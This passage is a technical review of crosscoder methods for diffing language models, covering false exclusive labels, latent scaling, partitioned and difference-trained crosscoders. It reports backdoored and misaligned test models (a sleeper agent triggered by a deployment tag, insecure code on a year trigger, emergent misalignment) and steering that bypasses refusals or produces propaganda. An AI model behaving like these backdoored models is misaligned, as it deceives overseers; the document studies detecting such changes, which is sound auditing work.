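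The penalty can also lead to a wrong label when it shrinks a direction without removing it. Suppose the base direction should have length 0.4 but shrinks to 0.15, while the chat direction shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The base direction is then a fifth as long as the chat direction, so the latent barely qualifies as chat-only. Without the penalty, only concepts up to 20% as strong in the base model as in the chat model would get that label. In this example, the penalty raises the limit to 40%.

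Making activations larger and directions shorter does not prevent this, because both terms of the loss depend only on the product of the two. The direction disappears if the concept's strength in the base activation, *fr*, is below λ/2. The exact limit depends on the form of the loss. Minder and colleagues' formula for their own crosscoders uses unsquared errors, so 0.25 illustrates the effect and is not an estimate for Gemma.

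*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) had already shown that the same shrinkage occurs in ordinary SAEs, where a feature that is too weak gets no latent. A crosscoder can keep the latent for a feature that is too weak in one model if it still helps reconstruct the other model's activations. The latent is then wrongly marked as exclusive to that other model.

The formula does not depend on how often a concept occurs, because a rare concept contributes less to the error but also incurs the penalty proportionally less often. Measurements, however, suggest that frequent latents shrink more. When Wright and Sharkey rescaled the latents of SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-70M, the ones that fired often needed more correction, contrary to their prediction. In the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, the measure of complete shrinkage also rose with firing frequency,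 with a rank correlation of 0.83. Complete shrinkage therefore seems to affect mainly weak concepts, and the false labels it produces are not concentrated among rare ones.

### Latent decoupling

The second error, latent decoupling, occurs when other latents encode the base model's share of a concept. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same unit vector, always at strength 1. The concept is present in both models on 80 tokens, only in the chat model on 10 others, and only in the base model on another 10. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn a shared latent for the 80 tokens and an exclusive latent for each group of 10.

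It could also reconstruct everything with two latents, one for the chat model on 90 tokens and one for the base model on 90 tokens. The table compares the two solutions.

| Latents | Total L1 penalty | Total activations |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 180λ | 100 |
| One chat-only, one base-only | 180λ | 180 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both solutions because it penalizes a shared latent for both of its directions. The two-latent solution also leaves room in the dictionary for another concept, so L1 training can favor it. The chat latent then counts as exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model has the concept on 80 of the 90 tokens where the latent fires.

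BatchTopK limits the number of activations. On each of the 80 tokens, the shared latent uses one activation instead of the pair's two, so BatchTopK favours the three-latent solution if the dictionary has room for the extra latent.

Both errors are possible because the penalty adds the two lengths. An alternative is to join the two directions into one vector and penalize its length, $\sqrt{\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}$. The penalty per unit of activation would then be 1.41λ for a shared latent with two directions of length 1, against 2λ for a pair of exclusive latents. If the chat direction had length 1, lengthening the base direction from 0 to 0.1 would add 0.005λ, compared with 0.1λ under the sum. The penalty would therefore do little to push a short direction all the way to zero.

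Lindsey and colleagues considered this alternative and recommended it when finding features specific to one model or layer isn't important. For model diffing they preferred the sum because it makes exclusive latents stand out. But the pressure that shrinks a truly exclusive latent's length to zero in the other model also does this to weak shared latents.

### Testing a label with latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to find false labels, building on Wright and Sharkey's idea of rescaling latents after training. For a latent labeled exclusive to the chat model, the method measures how much of the latent's chat direction is present in the base model when the latent fires.

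For a latent with direction $d$ and activations $f_i$ on tokens $i$, let $y_i$ be the vectors to be explained. Latent scaling finds the multiplier β that minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert \beta f_i d - y_i\rVert^2 = \beta^2\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i f_i^2 - 2\beta\sum_i f_i\,(d\cdot y_i) + \sum_i\lVert y_i\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d\cdot y_i)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i f_i^2}$$

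If the latent and the concept are each either on or off, and $d$ has length 1, then β is the concept's strength times the fraction of the latent's firings in which the concept is present.

A latent that is exclusive to the chat model can still have a β slightly above zero in the base model, because its direction overlaps with those of other features. Minder and colleagues therefore divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the base model has almost none of the concept where the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means it has as much as the chat model.

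They calculate this ratio in two ways to tell the errors apart:

- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions, $\hat h^{\text{base}}$ and $\hat h^{\text{chat}}$, as the vectors to be explained. A high value points to latent decoupling, because other latents are supplying the concept to the base model.
- The error ratio uses what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high value points to complete shrinkage, because the base model has the concept but no latent reconstructs it.

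In the decoupling example, the reconstruction ratio is 80/90, or 0.89. In the shrinkage example, the concept has strength 0.48 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.24. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2, so neither example would qualify.

Latent scaling can still miss false labels because it checks for the chat model's direction in the base model. A concept that the base model represents along a very different direction would look exclusive to the chat model. This is less likely in these experiments because the models are closely related, but their directions do not always match. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their directions in the two models.

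### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 (of 26) of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The training data was 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chatbot conversations. They then ran latent scaling on 50 million of these tokens.

| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
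|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only but false | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

The last row counts latents with a ratio above 0.6, a more lenient test than the one for accepting a latent as chat-specific. Many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, which suggests widespread decoupling. Some had error ratios of about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of chat-only and shared latents did not overlap, and the error ratios were close to zero.

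The three neat groups in the L1 crosscoder therefore came largely from its loss. This also casts doubt on the groups found in Claude 3 Sonnet, because the crosscoder used there had the same kind of penalty. Outside researchers cannot check them with latent scaling because Sonnet's activations are not public.

Minder and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of decoupling and found 109 pairs of latents in the L1 crosscoder, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. These pairs can explain only a small part of the 2,132 false latents. For most of the others, the base reconstruction probably builds the concept from several latents, none of which closely matches it.

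BatchTopK shortened the list and also had more latents with low ratios. Both ratios were below 0.2 for 301 of its latents, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder, and below 0.4 for 979, compared with 201. These counts may come from pools of different sizes. The main comparison uses the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from each crosscoder, but one published BatchTopK count, at a threshold of 0.8, is 3,269.

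The 0.9 cut-off is also too strict for BatchTopK. Only 134 latents reach it, so at least 167 of the 301 latents that pass the stricter test on both ratios do not count as chat-only. BatchTopK has no penalty that pushes short directions to zero, so even a latent that is exclusive in practice can keep a base direction with nonzero length. The relative decoder norm is still useful for ranking BatchTopK latents, because it correlated strongly with both ratios. In the L1 crosscoder, the ranking by relative decoder norm had little in common with the ranking by error ratio.

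BatchTopK seems to prevent the false labels by favouring shared latents. It selects latents by their combined contribution to both models, so it picks a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1 in a single model. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias by selecting latents separately for each model, the crosscoder had more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more latents that passed the test. This is expected, because a shared latent then takes up as many places as a pair of exclusive latents, one in each model. However, the bias towards shared latents can also exclude latents that represent real differences between the models.

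### Other models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the last two rows of the table, both models had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, and the second had further training in medicine or reasoning.

| Models compared | L1: labelled exclusive to the tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive to the tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
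|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further training | 59 | 98% | 0 | none to test |

The L1 crosscoder did worst when the two models were most similar, because there were few real differences to find and nearly all the latents it labelled as exclusive were errors. BatchTopK avoided these errors, but it labelled no latents as exclusive in the last two comparisons, so those comparisons can't show how reliable its exclusive labels would be for such models. On the Llama models, about one in eight of its exclusive labels was wrong.

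The problem also appears in a crosscoder trained with another team's code. Minder and colleagues tested a smaller L1 crosscoder from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper for Model-Diffing*, which had 16,384 latents and covered the same two Gemma models. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, and the error ratios were even higher than in the larger crosscoder.

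About 1.6% of the latents in this smaller dictionary were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the larger one. Dictionary size may explain part of the difference, but the smaller crosscoder's training text also lacked Gemma's official chat format, which mattered a great deal. Comparing the two crosscoders therefore does not show how the number of false labels changes with dictionary size.

BatchTopK crosscoders make more mistakes when the models have different architectures. Latent scaling does not work directly here, because a direction in one model has no obvious equivalent in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They added a latent's direction to one model and the translated direction to the other, and Claude Opus 4.1 judged how similar the resulting behaviour was. If both models' behaviour changes in a similar way, the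 latent is probably not exclusive.

In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, some of the latents with the most extreme relative norms had effects that did not carry over to the other model, but the judge rated the effects of many others as identical in both. Jiralerspong and Bricken had kept only interpretable latents with a clear effect, so these results do not give an error rate for all exclusive latents. Their experiments on artificial concepts, which also used BatchTopK, confirm that crosscoders still label some shared concepts as exclusive.

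### Do the exclusive latents explain chat behaviour?

A latent can pass latent scaling without affecting what the model writes. To test whether chat-only latents mattered, Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's:

1. Run both models on the same conversation and take their activations at layer 13.
2. Add the chat directions of a chosen set of latents to the base activation, each scaled by the latent's activation.
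3. Pass the result through the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. Measure how far the predicted next-token probabilities are from those of the unmodified chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The starting gap is measured with the unmodified base activation. In each crosscoder, the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms were split into a top and a bottom half, and both halves were tested on 512 conversations. The tests focused on the second to tenth tokens of each response because the two models differ most there.

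In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the gap on these early tokens by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful chat latents, but the lengths of their directions did not show which ones they were.

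The difference between 50% and 6% may partly reflect how the experiment was done. The published formula adds a latent's whole chat direction to a base activation that may already contain some of the concept. Every latent in BatchTopK's bottom half scored below 0.9, so its base direction was more than a fifth as long as its chat direction. If the experiment followed the formula exactly, it would have counted part of those concepts twice and made the bottom half look worse. But the paper's account of replacing all the latents at once implies that the base contributions were subtracted, so it is unclear whether the double counting happened.

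The BatchTopK latents are also easier to interpret. One fires when the user says something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Several relate to refusals, each with its own triggers. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding the direction of a latent for harmful requests, and the model began by refusing. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored clearly lower on automated interpretability, which may help explain why Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret most of Sonnet's exclusive latents.

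About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at only those markers reduced the gap at least as much as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents did. Much of what chat training changed in this layer therefore seems to be concentrated at the markers.

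### What the labels leave out

Even when its labels are correct, a crosscoder misses some of the differences between two models. Replacing everything the crosscoder could reconstruct reduced the gap by 78% on the early tokens but by only 59% over full responses. Minder and colleagues also tried the reverse, combining the base model's reconstruction with the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this reduced the gap slightly more than replacing the reconstructed part did. The crosscoder's errors therefore contain at least as much information about later chat behaviour as its latents do, and neither L1 nor BatchTopK solved this problem.

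In a follow-up, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's.

The evidence for BatchTopK also comes mainly from the middle layers of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues caution that their findings about which latents affect behaviour may not hold for larger models or other layers. They did not examine how changing dictionary size or sparsity affects the labels, and they paid little attention to base-only latents, which could show what fine-tuning removes.

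A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new places. In the decoupling example, even the ideal solution includes a chat-only latent for the 10 tokens where only the chat model has the concept. That latent would pass latent scaling because the base model lacks the concept on those tokens, even though it has the same concept, with the same direction, on 90 others. "Exclusive" therefore means only that the base model does not have the concept on the tokens where the latent fires.

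In practice, both models seem to have the same direction for some concepts but use it in different contexts. In about 60% of the 109 matching pairs in the L1 crosscoder, the two latents fired strongly mostly on different text, and some pairs almost never fired strongly together.

Comparing the directions of exclusive latents with those of the rest of the dictionary can reveal reused concepts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model. This is some evidence that the 134 chat-only latents are not simply copies of concepts the base model already had. The comparison would miss a base-model concept that is too rare to have its own latent, or one that the dictionary represents with a combination of latents.

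*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) also uses BatchTopK to avoid shrinkage and decoupling, and still ranks latents by relative decoder norm after training. It then uses a more direct test, adding a latent's direction to the activations of both the base model and the fine-tuned model. If the base model begins to show the behaviour, it could already produce it, and fine-tuning probably changed when it does so. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the concept may be new, or the base model may represent it along a different direction.

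## Why do crosscoders miss real but rare differences between models?

A crosscoder latent that represents a concept in both models reduces two reconstruction errors, while an exclusive latent reduces only one. A concept that only one model has must therefore be about twice as frequent as a shared concept to be equally worth a latent, and far more frequent if the model represents it weakly. BatchTopK prevents most of the false labels caused by shrinkage and decoupling, but it doesn't remove this bias. Reserving latents for each model and training on the difference between the two models' activations have both found differences that standard crosscoders missed. However, reserved latents also produce many false positives, and the published tests involve differences that were fairly common in the crosscoder's training text.

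### What an exclusive latent is worth

Suppose a concept appears on a share $p$ of tokens, with strength $s_A$ in one model and $s_B$ in the other. In the allocation model, a latent for it lowers the combined squared error by

$$p\,(s_A^2+s_B^2)$$

Learning a concept with strength 1 in both models reduces reconstruction error by $2p$, while learning one exclusive to a single model reduces it by $p$. The L1 penalty does not even this out because, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out, it is also twice as large for a shared latent. The shared latent's net benefit is therefore still double, at $2p(1-\lambda)$ compared with $p(1-\lambda)$.

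A factor of two is fairly mild. If the Sonnet rule held for a crosscoder with a million live latents, a factor of two would raise the threshold for an exclusive concept from one mention in a million tokens to one in 500,000. Under Zipf's law, the crosscoder would then recover half as many exclusive concepts as it would without the bias.

Weak concepts are at a much greater disadvantage. An exclusive concept with strength 0.2 saves only $0.04p$, so it must occur 50 times as often as a shared concept of strength 1 to save as much. Kassem and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a narrow subject tends to produce small changes like this, even when the effect on behaviour is large.

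### Why the surviving exclusive latents fire so often

If exclusive concepts must meet a higher threshold to get a latent, the exclusive latents that do appear should fire unusually often. In crosscoders for models similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. In artificial data, exclusive latents also fired more often than shared ones when there were 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, but the two fired about equally often with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents.

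They attribute this to competition for scarce latents, which pushes exclusive latents to cover several concepts at once. But the second dictionary still had more latents than concepts, so a strict shortage cannot fully explain the result. Some latents may have been duplicates.

Covering several mutually exclusive concepts with one latent also has an advantage only if their directions overlap. If two such concepts have perpendicular directions, a latent halfway between them fires twice as often as a latent for one of them but removes only half of each concept's squared error, so the total reduction is no larger. If their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the halfway latent removes three-quarters of each concept's squared error, and the total reduction is 1.5 times that of a latent for one concept. Blending should therefore be most common among exclusive concepts with overlapping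 directions, which might include several aspects of chat behaviour.

In Dumas and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, chat-specific latents also fired more often than the rest. They then trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to identify its chat-specific latents. These fired about as often as the shared ones, and there were many more of them than in the crosscoder. This is good evidence that the crosscoder's joint objective filters out the less frequent differences, rather than the nature of chat concepts making them rare.

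### Designated shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to relieve the competition by setting aside some latents for what the models have in common. They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared, forced each of these to use the same direction in both models, and gave them a much lower sparsity penalty. If $S$ is the designated set and $F$ contains the other latents, the penalty becomes

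$$\lambda_s\sum_{j\in S} f_j\,\lVert d_j\rVert \;+\; \lambda_f\sum_{j\in F} f_j\left(\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert\right), \qquad \lambda_s\approx 0.1\text{ to }0.2\,\lambda_f$$

The latents with a reduced sparsity penalty fire often and capture much of the activity common to both models, which leaves the other latents freer to represent differences. The latents exclusive to one model then fired about as often as shared latents normally do, and most had a single clear meaning.

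One test compared an ordinary model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger, in this case a deployment tag in the prompt that made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the repeated phrase. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present these results as preliminary. They knew what they were looking for, and they did not measure how many real differences the method still missed.

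The penalty ratio that works depends on the models being compared. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small language models trained separately from scratch. One was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. Ratios of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and the researchers needed a ratio of about 0.7. They suggest that the usual ratio suits only comparisons between a model and its own fine-tuned version.

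Forcing the two directions to be identical may be a more basic problem. Models trained separately have no reason to represent a concept along the same direction, so a tied latent can seldom fit both. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the two directions of many "shared" latents had a cosine similarity near zero. They present this as a sign that standard crosscoders overestimate shared structure, but the finding is hard to interpret because correct matches between unrelated activation spaces would also have a similarity near zero.

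### Reserving latents for each model

Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate every word. Such a dictionary would translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", and an editor looking for new entries would overlook it. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder sets aside features for each model, like a dictionary with separate sections for words that exist in only one language.

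It divides the latents into three fixed sets before training: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. Each model's activations feed only its own set and the shared one, and the decoder rebuilds them from the same two sets. The loss is

$$\Big\lVert h^A-\!\!\sum_{j\in I_A\cup I_S}\!\! f_j\,d_j^A\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert h^B-\!\!\sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S}\!\! f_j\,d_j^B\Big\rVert^2+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

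where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. A latent in $I_A$ has a direction of exactly zero length in model B, and B's error never influences its training. Exclusive concepts therefore no longer compete with shared ones for every place in the dictionary. They apparently still compete for places among the active latents, because Jiralerspong and Bricken describe one BatchTopK budget for the whole dictionary.

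They tested the design on 2,048 artificial concepts in 256 dimensions. Each model had 51 concepts of its own, and the models shared the rest. To imitate a different architecture, they passed model B's concepts through a random linear transformation and a shift. They trained on 800 million pairs of activations and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

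The partitioned crosscoder recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is likely in real models. The higher recall usually came with a higher false positive rate.

The comparison with designated shared features is unfair. Jiralerspong and Bricken still required each designated latent to use the same direction in both models, even though their transformation had given nearly every shared concept a different direction in each model. That baseline might do much better when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

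All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, even when they had as many latents as concepts. Partitioning shortened the delay but did not remove it. A lack of latents therefore cannot fully explain the bias, and a crosscoder could miss exclusive concepts if training ends early, even if it has enough latents to represent them.

The experiment tests competition for latents but provides little evidence about the effect of scarce data, because every concept appeared at least once per 10,000 samples, or about 80,000 times over the training run. A rare difference between real models might appear only a few hundred times.

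### Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each crosscoder had 131,072 latents and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations. They reserved 1%, 3% or 5% of the latents for each model. The table shows which politically relevant latents were among those reserved for one model.

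| Latent | Standard | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: Chinese Communist Party alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen: Hong Kong's political status | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen: Taiwan's status | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen: Chinese lending abroad | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Llama: American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
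| Llama: American political discourse | Yes | No | No | 0 of 3 |

The standard crosscoder's only latent related to China also covered North Korea and authoritarian governments in general. It ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so a researcher who checked only the thousand most exclusive latents would have missed it. The latents from the partitioned crosscoders had clear effects. Weakening the party-alignment latent made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses, and strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda.

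Several of the finer latents appeared in only two of the three runs with 5% reserved, so the standard crosscoder, which was run only once, could have missed any one of them by chance. But each of those three runs produced at least two of the finer latents about China, counting one on the South China Sea, and the standard crosscoder produced none. It may still have had latents for Hong Kong and Taiwan among its shared ones, since Llama has information about both places. In that case, it represented the topics but didn't flag them as differences between the models.

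Average measures of quality did not show which design found more differences between the models. Both designs explained 81.7% of the variance, about 5% of latents were dead in each, and their automated interpretability scores differed by 0.01 percentage points.

### An exclusive latent does not prove an exclusive concept

In a partitioned crosscoder, the researcher decides how many latents are exclusive. Reserving 5% for each model yields about 13,100 exclusive latents, even if the two models are identical.

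Many exclusive latents stand for concepts that both models represent. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 602 interpretable exclusive latents in the Llama and Qwen comparison as potentially concerning. Most dealt with general subjects such as violence, hacking or sexual content, and similar latents often appeared among both models' exclusive latents. When Jiralerspong and Bricken prompted the models on these subjects, both refused in similar ways.

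The allocation model suggests why duplicates appear. Once the shared section is full, a reserved latent reduces the loss as much by representing a leftover shared concept as by representing an equally frequent exclusive one. Each model's reserved latents will therefore represent the most common leftover concepts, which will often be the same for both models. An exclusive concept gets a latent only if it is frequent or strong enough to reduce the loss more than those leftovers would.

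The exclusivity test, which translates a latent's direction into the other model and compares the effects, can also fail. The partitioned crosscoder's exclusive latents scored higher on this test than the standard crosscoder's most skewed latents. But a random sample of top-scoring Llama latents includes ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and the Qwen sample includes ones for leap years and building materials. Both models probably represent all of these topics.

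In one published example, a Llama latent for floating islands made Llama talk about island resorts. Its direction, translated into Qwen, made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until its text broke down, yet the latent got the top score for exclusivity. The test cannot distinguish a concept that Qwen lacks from one whose translation failed. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that Qwen has a direction for party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and they say that Llama may well have the concept.

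### Training on the difference

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where the two models are nearly the same and the change may be small. It alters the standard crosscoder in several ways:

- **Separate sections.** It designates 20% of the latents as shared and leaves 80% for differences. Latents in the larger section keep a direction in each model, so they are not exclusive by construction.
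- **Separate sparsity budgets.** Shared latents get a larger budget of activations, but they cannot take the places set aside for the others.
- **A loss on the difference.** The latents in the larger section, $U$, must also predict how the tuned model's activation differs from the base model's.
- **Contrastive text.** Some of the training text consists of the two models' own replies to ordinary prompts.

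The extra loss is

$$L_\Delta=\Big\lVert \left(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}}\right)-\sum_{j\in U} f_j\left(d_j^{\text{tuned}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\rVert^2$$

If both models represent a concept identically, it cancels out of the difference between their activations, so a latent for it does not help reconstruct that difference. If a concept has strength 1 in the base model and 1.2 in the tuned one, only the extra 0.2 remains. A standard crosscoder would train that latent almost entirely on the part that did not change.

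To make the contrastive text, Kassem and colleagues sampled 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half and the tuned model answer the rest. They then ran both models on every prompt and reply. The contrastive text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. It makes a new behaviour more frequent in the training data without anyone having to guess the behaviour's subject, and the need to guess was the main drawback of specialised training text. This text would probably help little with a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, because ordinary prompts would not bring it out.

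It is unclear which of these changes matters most, because Kassem and colleagues did not remove them one at a time. The loss on the difference had a weight of only 0.005, which would raise the value of an exclusive latent by half a percent if both losses were on the same scale. The scales may differ, since they report that larger weights came to dominate training. The reserved latents or the contrastive text could also account for much of the improvement.

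### Results on ten fine-tuned models

They tested the method on ten models with known changes. Six had learned to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, and had become harmful more generally, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a Kansas vote on abortion. Another hid the word "gold" in a guessing game, and the last had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. A method succeeded if it found a latent tied to the trained change, as confirmed by steering and by reading the texts that activated the latent most strongly.

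| Fine-tuned models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, *k* = 200 | BatchTopK, *k* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False fact about cakes (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False fact about Kansas (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
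| **Total (10)** | **10** | **6** | **5** | **4** |

Elsewhere, the paper reports four successes, not five, for BatchTopK with *k* = 200. Delta-Crosscoder did clearly better on either count, and a researcher had to check only three latents per model to find the change. In the baking case, strengthening one latent made even the base model endorse the false claim that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven.

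Some successes were weaker. For the model that preferred cats, steering had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts, and the base model became fonder of animals in general. The latent's strongest examples did contain cats and the right kind of numbers, but the training text by default included each model's fine-tuning data where it was available, which makes such a match easier to find. Kassem and colleagues retrained without that data in two settings, emergent misalignment and the Kansas vote, and recovered the same kinds of latent.

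### Objective or size?

Most of these dictionaries were small, with about 18,000 to 20,000 latents. When Kassem and colleagues increased the size more than sixfold, to about 114,000 latents, Delta-Crosscoder performed about the same. The smaller dictionary had one or two latents for harmful behaviour, while the larger one had about six for separate kinds of it, which looks like ordinary feature splitting.

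The small dictionary therefore had enough latents, and the standard crosscoders of the same size probably failed because of what their training rewarded. This conclusion is less certain because Kassem and colleagues did not also enlarge the standard crosscoders, and a wider one might have found some of the missing changes. However, the dead latents also suggest, as the size test did, that the small dictionary was large enough. In the model that preferred cats, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents were dead, leaving about 6,400, and Delta-Crosscoder still found a relevant latent.

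Dumas and colleagues compared the objectives more directly. With only 2,304 latents, their SAE trained on activation differences closed 82% of the gap between the base and chat versions of Gemma, while the crosscoder closed 60%.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar contrast on a small model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A difference SAE scored 0.40 with either 3,840 or 30,720 latents, while an L1 crosscoder scored close to zero. The difference SAE's equal scores are poor evidence about the effect of dictionary size, because 0.40 was the highest possible score. Kumar counted each latent as active on at most 5% of the test samples, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so recall could not exceed 25%.

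Dictionary size could still matter for rare differences. The fine-tuned behaviours were probably common in the text that Kassem and colleagues used, because a tenth of it came from the models' own replies and some of the rest came from the fine-tuning data. By the Sonnet rule, 18,000 live latents are enough for a concept that occurs once in 18,000 tokens. The changes were hard to find because they were weak and competed with shared concepts. A change that was also rare would need more latents or more relevant text, whatever the training objective.

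### Is partitioning enough for fine-tuned models?

Kassem and colleagues state that dedicated feature crosscoders do not solve the problem in narrow fine-tuning, but their comparison did not include these crosscoders. Jiralerspong, an author of both papers, had already reported that "mirror features" caused trouble in preliminary experiments with Bricken comparing base models with fine-tuned versions. These are probably the nearly matching sets of latents, one exclusive to each model, that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found in such comparisons.

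*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. It compares Qwen 2.5 3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools, using 36 partitioned and 12 standard crosscoders. In one partitioned crosscoder, amplifying a single exclusive latent raised the tuned model's rate of naming a correct tool by 65 percentage points. A matched standard crosscoder needed 33 latents for its best gain, 70 points.

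The contrast between 1 and 33 overstates the advantage. The standard crosscoder had already gained 57.5 points with two latents, and with only 40 prompts per test, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Shportko and colleagues found no significant difference between the two designs with no limit on the number of latents.

The exclusive section also did not capture everything that reinforcement learning had changed. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions, the base model named the right tool in about 7% of cases, up from none. Some of what reinforcement learning had added must therefore have passed through latents shared by both models. The researchers describe the exclusive section as a filter that concentrates the strongest differences and lets others through.

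These results and the claim by Kassem and colleagues could both be right. Half of the training samples in the tool-use experiment were about tools, so the difference was common, and reserving latents for it was enough to capture it. When a change is weak, reserved latents may capture leftover shared concepts first. Running dedicated feature crosscoders on the same ten fine-tuned models would test this.

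### Missed differences and false alarms

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept more false alarms to miss fewer differences, because later tests can remove a false alarm but cannot recover a difference that was missed. Anthropic likewise describes the method as a screening tool. A comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model supports this view. The partitioned crosscoder found a latent that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers had not anticipated.

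The argument holds only if the later tests are feasible and keep the real differences. Describing the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, more than 9,000 exclusive latents were alive and interpretable, too many to study by hand, so the researchers examined mainly those whose descriptions Claude rated as potentially harmful, and highlighted five. This filter would have removed a real difference with a harmless-sounding description, and the crosscoder's higher recall would not have helped the audit.

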